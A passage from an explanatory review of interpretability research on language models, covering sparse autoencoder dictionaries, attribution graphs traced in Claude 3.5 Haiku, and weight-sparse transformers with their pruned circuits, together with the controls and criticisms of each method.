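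The unstable features were also more superficial. Machine-written explanations of them mentioned a fragment of a word 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they covered much the same region of the activations in each dictionary. The dictionaries may divide up that region along different but equally accurate directions, as two maps of a field can use different grids. If so, the model does represent something in the region, but there may be no correct answer about which directions in it are the features.

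The objection is much weaker for GPT-2, because a dictionary built only from stable features explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It is harder to dismiss for Llama 3 8B, a far larger model, given the 30% figure for its dictionary.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Another check is to train a dictionary on a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the trained weights with random numbers. A language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, and the researchers measured how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave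 each token a fresh set of random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about chance.

Random networks probably score well because text itself is structured. A random network still turns the word "lion" into a consistent pattern of activations, so a dictionary can contain a "lion" feature that is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many tokens each feature responds to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random ones they still responded to only one or a few.

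So the result shows that an average interpretability score can't distinguish a learned concept from a word that was already in the input. It doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest Pythia models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer transformers and in models that play chess.

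In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model but made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the dictionary's directions had to stay close to their random starting values. On Gemma 2 2B, this "soft-frozen" dictionary explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. Its features were almost as easy to explain, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. It was also at least as good for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says people speak there.

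These numbers are less damning than they look, because a soft-frozen direction can move up to about 37 degrees from where it started. In a space with over 2,000 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always almost at right angles, so a move of 37 degrees towards a real feature is a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 58% and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Even so, the fixed random directions did as well as learned ones at finding a single feature that predicts a concept, such as the topic of a news story. A dictionary with over 70,000 entries will contain some that match almost any concept by luck.

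Their experiments on artificial data are harder to dismiss, because they knew the true features. They generated activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the rare concepts, which in a language model would presumably include much of its specialised knowledge.

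### Practical tasks

The practical usefulness of these features is also in doubt. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that, in detecting harmful requests from users, dictionary features did worse than a linear probe, which is a single direction fitted to labelled examples. They did especially badly on kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders as a result. Korznikov and colleagues count this work among a growing number of negative results on practical tasks.

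Defenders replied that the comparison favours the probe, because researchers train it to detect a chosen concept. A dictionary needs no labels and can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. This is a good reason to keep using dictionaries to generate ideas, but it is less convincing as a defence of the claim that they contain the model's own concepts. If the model had a feature for harmful intent and the dictionary had found it, that feature should detect harmful requests about as well as a probe does.

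### Explanations written and scored by machines

People can't explain 16 million features by hand, so researchers use language models to write and grade the explanations. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method in 2023, for the individual neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron based on passages that activated it. A model given only the explanation then predicted the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

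Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-confidence explanations more strictly. They checked whether the neurons were active on text that fitted the explanation and inactive on other text, and whether changing a neuron's activation changed the model's behaviour as the explanation implied. The explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the expected causal effect.

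Gao and colleagues found a weakness in the scoring that may have contributed. One neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still received a high score. The method mainly rewards an explanation for including the cases where the neuron is active, and penalises false alarms too little. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

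Newer studies often use a test called detection, which takes less compute. In it, a language model predicts from an explanation which passages activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so guessing would score about 0.5. Their Pythia features scored 0.72 on average, and the middle half of the scores fell between 0.62 and 0.80. Korznikov and colleagues' score of 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries comes from a similar test.

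An explanation that scores 0.90 can still produce many false alarms, because features are rarely active in ordinary text. The stable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries were active on about 0.44% of tokens. If someone used an explanation to classify every token and was right on 90% of both active and inactive tokens, only about 4% of the tokens they flagged as active would be real activations.

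Intruder-detection tests don't need a written explanation. A person or a language model sees, for example, four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The test measures whether the examples have something recognisable in common, as the human tests of units in image classifiers do. But a feature for the word "lion" would pass whether it came from a trained network or a random one, so intruder tests need the same controls as the other scores.

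To find out how much of a model the explanations account for, researchers have to run the model using activations predicted from the explanations. Gao and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 Small. A program described each feature as a set of short token patterns with wildcards, and the researchers used these patterns, instead of the real activations, to predict which features would be active. They then fed the reconstruction back into the model. The patterns fitted some features much better than others. For one feature, 97% of the predicted activations were real and the patterns predicted 56% of the real ones, while for another both figures were around 5%.

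With these explanations in place, GPT-2 Small predicted text better than a weak baseline, a table of which token tends to follow which. Larger and sparser dictionaries did better still. Token patterns cannot express an idea like "phrases about people being flawed", so explanations in ordinary English might recover much more. But checking them thoroughly for false alarms would require a large language model to predict every feature's activations on a great deal of text, which Gao and colleagues thought would take too much computation.

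## Tracing single answers in large language models

Dictionaries of features do not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing this process. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing one output token.

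### Building an attribution graph

The method relies on transcoders. Instead of reproducing activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, a transcoder takes in the same numbers as an MLP and imitates the MLP's output, using only a few active features, so it can stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

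feature's activation = JumpReLU(encoder weights · residual stream at its layer)

MLP output at layer n ≈ sum of contributions from active features in layers 1 to n

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model, but its errors build up from layer to layer. To study one prompt, the researchers add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's approximation. They also keep the original model's attention patterns, so that each head attends to the same positions, and hold a rescaling step fixed at its original values. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two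 models work in the same way.

With these quantities fixed, one active feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and connects to a "Texas" feature with a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. If everything else adds 1, the total is 3. This exceeds a threshold of 2.5, so the "Texas" feature is active at strength 3. The graph records all such influences between the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs. It also has error nodes, which stand for the corrections. These affect later features, but nothing in the graph leads into them, so the trace stops when it reaches one.

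Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A pruning program keeps the nodes that most influence the output. The pruned graph typically has 90% fewer nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour, but it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then label features by looking at text that activates them, and group related features by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but none of their methods could produce all the groups they needed.

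### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Features for "capital", some of which respond to the same idea in other languages, activate features that make the model name a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then jointly promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route to the answer, which seems to coexist with the two-step one.

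These findings describe the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on Haiku itself. After settling on the labels and groups, they inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected "Texas". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

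They also traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a set of features for California. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though some that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

The swap is the best evidence for the two-step account, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect "Sacramento". The effects on other features are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that when attention patterns are held fixed, a feature's direct effect on another is almost guaranteed to agree with the graph, so only the indirect effects really test it. The researchers often had to set features to values well below zero to change an answer, probably because the features they had found carried only part of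 the mechanism.

The explanation is short (find the state, then find its capital) and could cover every American city. But the model also needs a stored link from each city to its state and from each state to its capital, and a complete explanation would have to list those links.

### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the replacement model agrees with the original without error correction. In an 18-layer research model, with a transcoder of 10 million features, the two gave the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. However, the attention layers ran as usual, and the test didn't check whether anyone could understand the features. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared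 with 11.5% for the research model's.

Error nodes can account for a large part of a graph. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. When the research model completed "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", the score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from error nodes. A graph built with ordinary transcoders, which write to a single layer, scored only 0.37 on the same prompt. On a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit, the two graphs scored 0.80 and 0.78. The graphs for some prompts are much less complete. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling and it refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

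The fixed attention patterns leave another gap. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to it, which the induction circuit does explain. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is arguably a step backwards from older methods. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small explains attention heads but not the MLPs, so neither approach gives a complete account of even one prediction.

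Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that the published examples are a biased sample. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

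Cross-layer transcoders also achieve some of their simplicity by being less faithful to the original model. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contains a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merges this chain into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But it also omits an interaction shown in the ordinary graph, where "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other. If this interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model works.

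Two broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. The researchers also made the same changes inside the original model and the corrected replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for the next few steps than for a long chain.

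### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is a good test of whether a large model's behaviour has a simple explanation, because it has a short rule and researchers can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activate each feature. Each plot completely describes what activates its feature on these sums.

For 36 + 59, Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer separately. One feature is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and it activates features for sums ending in 5. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

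Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so this method works without carrying a 1, as long as the rough sum is off by less than 5. If Llama 3.1 8B adds in a similar way, that might explain why Mueller and colleagues had only partial success when they searched it for a carried digit. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described carrying the 1 as taught in school, so its explanation can't replace the trace.

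Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs of digits a lookup table. The model needs these features because no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. A feature adds up its inputs and is active if the total is high enough. If one feature were active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because these use the same four inputs in different pairs. The model therefore has to detect particular pairs first and then combine them.

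When the researchers inhibited the "ends in 6" features, Haiku confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Inhibiting "ends in 9" gave 91, though by the same logic it should have given 92. Haiku does seem to handle the last digit separately from the rough size, but its exact wrong answers are harder to predict.

The lookup features are also active in text without an explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. The feature for 6 and 9 is active here, and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is encouraging because one explanation covers behaviour in contexts that look unrelated. Researchers have not yet explained how a citation triggers the addition.

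### Heuristics and a helix

Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), analysed individual neurons and concluded that language models add with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple pattern, such as "the answer is in this range" or "the answer has this remainder", and the right answer is the one that most of them support.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line for the number's size with circles on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. A number's position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives its last digit. Models can then add by combining angles, much as the small networks trained on modular addition do. Keeping only the line and circles from the representation preserved much of the models' performance.

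These accounts are mostly compatible. A feature for sums ending in 5 responds to one point on the 10-circle, and a feature for sums near 92 responds to a stretch of the line. The helix describes how the model lays out numbers, while the heuristics describe the parts of the model that use that layout. Ameisen and colleagues consider their work complementary to the helix account and broadly in agreement with the bag of heuristics. They mainly add to the latter by showing how the heuristics feed into one another.

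The accounts differ more on how the model combines the two numbers. Looking up a pair of digits in a table and adding two angles are different mechanisms, even when they give the same last digit. The clock and pizza methods showed how easily an explanation based on one method can score well on a network that uses another. Some features in Haiku, such as those for numbers that begin with 95, also don't fit the helix. On the other hand, a transcoder divides a computation into separate features whether or not the model does, so a smooth rotation might look like a table in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide the computation.

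### How long a full account of addition would be

The outline above is about a paragraph long. A more detailed account would also list the 55 possible pairs of last digits and the ranges that the rough features cover, and might take a few pages.

A complete account in terms of features would be much longer. In the research model, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition. At 50 bytes each, the allowance used earlier for GPT-4's dictionary, their labels would take up about 147 kilobytes. A table of all 10,000 answers would take up at most 30 kilobytes, since each answer has at most three digits. The labels alone would therefore take up about five times as much space as the table, and a complete account would also have to describe the connections between the features.

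This comparison somewhat exaggerates how long an explanation based on features would need to be. Many of the features are also used in other tasks, as the *Polymer* example shows, so a manual for the whole model would need to describe them only once. Many also belong to families that one sentence could describe. But the list leaves out the attention patterns and error nodes, which a full explanation would have to cover. The evidence so far suggests that the main idea behind the model's addition can be explained briefly, but that explaining everything the model does when it adds would take much longer.

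Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled features when they relied on examples of text alone. For instance, they took a feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. A plot of 10,000 cases can correct the labels for addition, but not for something like refusals, where the researchers expect the problem to be worse. Labels can also make features seem more general than they are. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature active on all twelve.

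### Curves, neurons and other models

Anthropic's next detailed study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), suggests one way to shorten such explanations. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. The model must track how many characters are already on the line and compare that number with the width. Features in the dictionary each respond to a range of character counts, but together they trace a single curve. Attention heads rotate this curve to compare the count with the line width. A description of the curve is shorter than a list of features and their connections, as a geometric description was for the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Researchers had to recognise the geometry themselves, though, because the attribution graph shows only the separate features.

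Circuits can also be traced through the model's own neurons, without transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures, although they expected graphs made from neurons to be useful too. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (November 2025) that circuits made from neurons are about as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features, and that around a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. Because neurons are part of the model, a circuit made from them needs neither an imitation of the MLPs nor error nodes to correct that imitation. But neurons can be polysemantic, so even a small circuit may be hard to put into words.

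*ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers found very similar circuitry for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which also recalls the state first and then its capital. This suggests that the two-step process isn't specific to Haiku or to one tracing method, although the evidence still covers only one simple kind of question.

*ADAG* also tries to remove the manual work, by sorting the parts of a graph into 64 clusters and having a language model describe them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which studies Google's Gemma-2-2B, has a language model write four or five variants of a prompt, changing the people or places but keeping the wording similar, to help work out what each feature responds to. Such automation could greatly reduce the hours spent on each prompt, but it would not recover what the error nodes and fixed attention patterns leave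 out.

In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for tracing popular models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Training the transcoders takes considerable computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that it would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version with a larger set of features.

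Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, and newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Each attribution graph explains only one token, so tracing one such answer in full could take thousands of graphs.

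## Models trained to have few connections

Ordinary training rewards a language model only for accurate predictions, not for using methods that people can follow. In 2020, Olah's team hoped that someone would train networks in which every neuron has a single meaning. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related idea in late 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained language models while holding nearly all of the weights at zero.

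In an ordinary, dense model, a neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream, where each channel is one number in the running list. With 2,048 channels, as in most of the OpenAI models, such a neuron has 4,096 weights. A neuron in a weight-sparse model may have only a handful of connections, so there is less room for mixing meanings and a reader has far fewer weights to follow.

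### The training rule

The models predict Python code. After every training step, a program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A removed connection can return, because the next step also updates the weights that were set to zero. Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0, and the program keeps two after each step. If the next update changes them to 0.8, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the program keeps 0.8 and 0.3, so the fourth connection replaces the second.

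Training starts with all the weights in use. The fraction allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily, usually over the first half of training, to as little as 1 in 1,000. Gao and colleagues also let only a quarter of the activations at each point be nonzero.

One component stays dense. It is a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token based only on the current token, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Its function is easy to understand, but writing out all its entries would take a lot of space.

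### Finding the smallest circuit

To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible completions. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then pruned each model separately for each task. A node, in their terms, is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Every node gets an on/off switch, and a node that is switched off stays at its average activation over the training text. With the model's weights fixed, a second round of training adjusts the switches to minimise

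task loss + penalty × number of nodes left on

A switch is either on or off, so it has no slope to follow. This training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The goal is the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right completion.

The main comparison was between a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary code, so a difference in overall ability can't explain the result. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about 16 times fewer edges. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the sparse model running severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

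Counting edges favours the sparse model to some extent. Twenty nodes that feed into twenty others can have 400 edges in a dense model, but far fewer when most weights are zero. Counting edges still seems reasonable, since a full explanation would have to include each one, but counting nodes might give a smaller ratio.

### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In code such as `print("hello`, two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where its sign makes the model favour the matching mark.

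Gao and colleagues are confident that this is how the model does the task. They tested one implication of their account, that the head always searches with the same signal, on the full range of training text. Fixing the signal at a constant raised the model's loss by only 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero. Even the second increase is small, which suggests that the whole mechanism contributes little to the model's overall performance.

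The explanation covers 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the model. One node in the circuit keeps the same meaning throughout the training text. Its value is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked that example because it is clear, and not every node is so consistent.

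### Counting brackets

A second circuit decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two. The simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges. One attention head detects opening brackets and attends to all tokens about equally, so it averages this signal over the text so far. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list within a list.

In an invented example, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full, unpruned model makes this mistake on long lists. They also got it to mistake a flat list for a nested one by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment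 before the list.

These are good tests because the researchers predicted the failures from the circuit and then observed them in the whole model. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, but this is weaker evidence that they use the same method, since many ways of counting brackets would work less well over a longer text.

The figure of 7 nodes and 4 edges understates the circuit's complexity, though. The researchers removed by hand some components that seemed to duplicate others, and scaled up what remained to compensate. Replacing one such component in the full model with a scaled copy of the signal it seemed to repeat raised the loss by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 for deleting it, so the component and the signal were similar but not identical. The short description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with 1,217 connections between them.

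The team chose three circuits to examine closely because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues report that an H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise. They expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and that nobody will build a frontier model this way.

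For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but also makes the model's predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better, but the team could not get past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey.

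Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3. Such models could show researchers what to look for in larger ones. They concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. They tested only simple tasks, so their evidence can't show whether this is the case.

### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models might help to explain dense ones even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and connected the two with bridges. Each bridge is a pair of maps that translate between the two models' activations at some layer, one in each direction. They trained the maps to translate accurately. They also ran hybrids, in which one model processes the text up to some layer and the other takes over, and trained these to match the dense model's predictions.

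In the first test, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They worked out how one channel in the sparse model would have to change to indicate a single quotation mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second test, they altered a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker.

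Both tests used four-layer models. The tests show that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that influences the dense model, but not that the dense model computes or uses that direction by the same steps.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, looked more directly at whether sparse and dense models share circuits, using transformers trained to write steps of simple logical proofs. The circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than chance. They overlapped a great deal when compared by which attention heads ranked highest, but much of this came from breaking ties between heads in the same order each time, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. These models had about 416 million weights, but at most 90% were zero, so they don't show that the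 much sparser OpenAI design scales.

### A replication and a nonsense task

Early in 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, an AI safety fellowship, repeated the OpenAI experiment with models trained on short stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified version of the indirect-object task, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark. On the first two, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a narrower margin. The replication measured circuit size by counting nodes, so the advantage of sparse models isn't just a result of counting edges.

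The replication also tested whether the circuits reflect what the full model does. Earlier researchers had given reason to doubt this by applying similar masks to networks with random weights and finding subnetworks that did well on image tasks. A random network hasn't learned to recognise anything, so the search for a mask must have produced the ability. A circuit found in a trained model may still be real, but good performance after pruning is weak evidence that it was there before.

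The clearest control was a nonsense task in which the circuit had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, instead of "he" and "she". The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar score. Circuit size is therefore some evidence of whether a circuit reflects what the model learned, but a 30-node circuit could be entirely a product of the pruning.

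Some nodes played different roles in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One node distinguished questions from other sentences in the pruned circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question. In another case, a head in the full model attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit left out everything that directs the head's attention, so the head attended equally to all tokens. The circuit still worked because the only signals left for the head to copy were strong on names and weak elsewhere.

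Pruned circuits also generalised differently from the full model. In the indirect-object task, the pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name. A circuit can solve these by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the second method. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that got almost all of these sentences wrong.

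One cause may be the rescaling step before the output. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and rescaling magnifies whatever remains, so a few weak contributions can look decisive. When the researcher fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. Others have suggested ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of nodes.

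The replication gives strong reason to doubt the pruning method but little reason to doubt sparse training. It weakens the evidence for the figure of 16, because the pruning might exploit sparse models more than dense ones, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a pruning method that passes these controls. The replication differed from the original in one important way, setting ablated nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This usually gave smaller circuits, but the researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, although they would have added around 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name.

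The string and bracket circuits are better supported than the average, since Gao and colleagues checked them by hand and, for the brackets, predicted errors in the unpruned model. But they acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. It was much harder to meet its requirement that an irrelevant node can take any of its usual values, instead of only its average.

### Explaining one weight at a time

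Sparse models can also be tested for readability without pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each weight matters across the whole range of training text, without choosing a task in advance. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python functions to describe those tokens. For example, a function might return "true" on the words "import" and "from".

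To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function is true, and then only where it is false. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function is true leaves a rise of 0.0001, that recovers 90% of the effect. Restoring it only where the function is false should then recover very little. A weight counts as interpretable if restoring it where the function is true recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring it where the function is false recovers at most 25%, and the function is true on no more than half of the text. The stricter version of the test requires a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

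| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new sample | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Replication's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract of this work for the ICML conference, gives the more lenient figures. The fairest comparison is between the two models from the replication, which share an architecture and training data. Of these, the sparse model leads by about six to one on the stricter test. The percentages themselves are less reliable, because they varied by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the functions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

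This supports sparse training without relying on pruned circuits. The standard is modest, however, because a function identifies when a weight matters but not what the weight does in those cases. The standard may also miss weights that have a good explanation, because the functions use only nearby tokens and can't express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

The explanations aren't short either. For OpenAI's model, the median function was 186 characters long, while a weight stored at 16 bits takes 2 bytes, plus a few more to record its position. Describing every weight separately would therefore take many times more space than the model itself. Describing weights in groups can shorten the explanation. For example, a neuron that detects numbers has nine nonzero input weights, several of which respond to numbers with a particular count of digits, and one sentence can describe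 them all.

### Sparsity without the full cost

Several later projects tried to get some of these benefits more cheaply. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, started from a trained dense model and approximated each weight matrix by a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each intermediate unit reads from a few channels through A and writes to a few through B. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the nonzero values with further training. The resulting model had 26.8 million nonzero weights and a loss of 3.44. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45. The conversion used less than 1% as much text as training from scratch, not counting the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2.

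On two of four tasks, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did almost no harm or even helped, which casts doubt on those two circuits. But Yan and colleagues trained this model without sparse activations and selected its circuits by a simpler ranking, so the problem may not apply to OpenAI's models. They also applied their method to a model with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one of its matrices.

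Another option is to make attention sparse and leave the weights dense. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further with a penalty on every link between two tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters kept only 0.44% of its links, while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. This could help explain the attention patterns that attribution graphs leave unexplained, but the MLPs remain dense.

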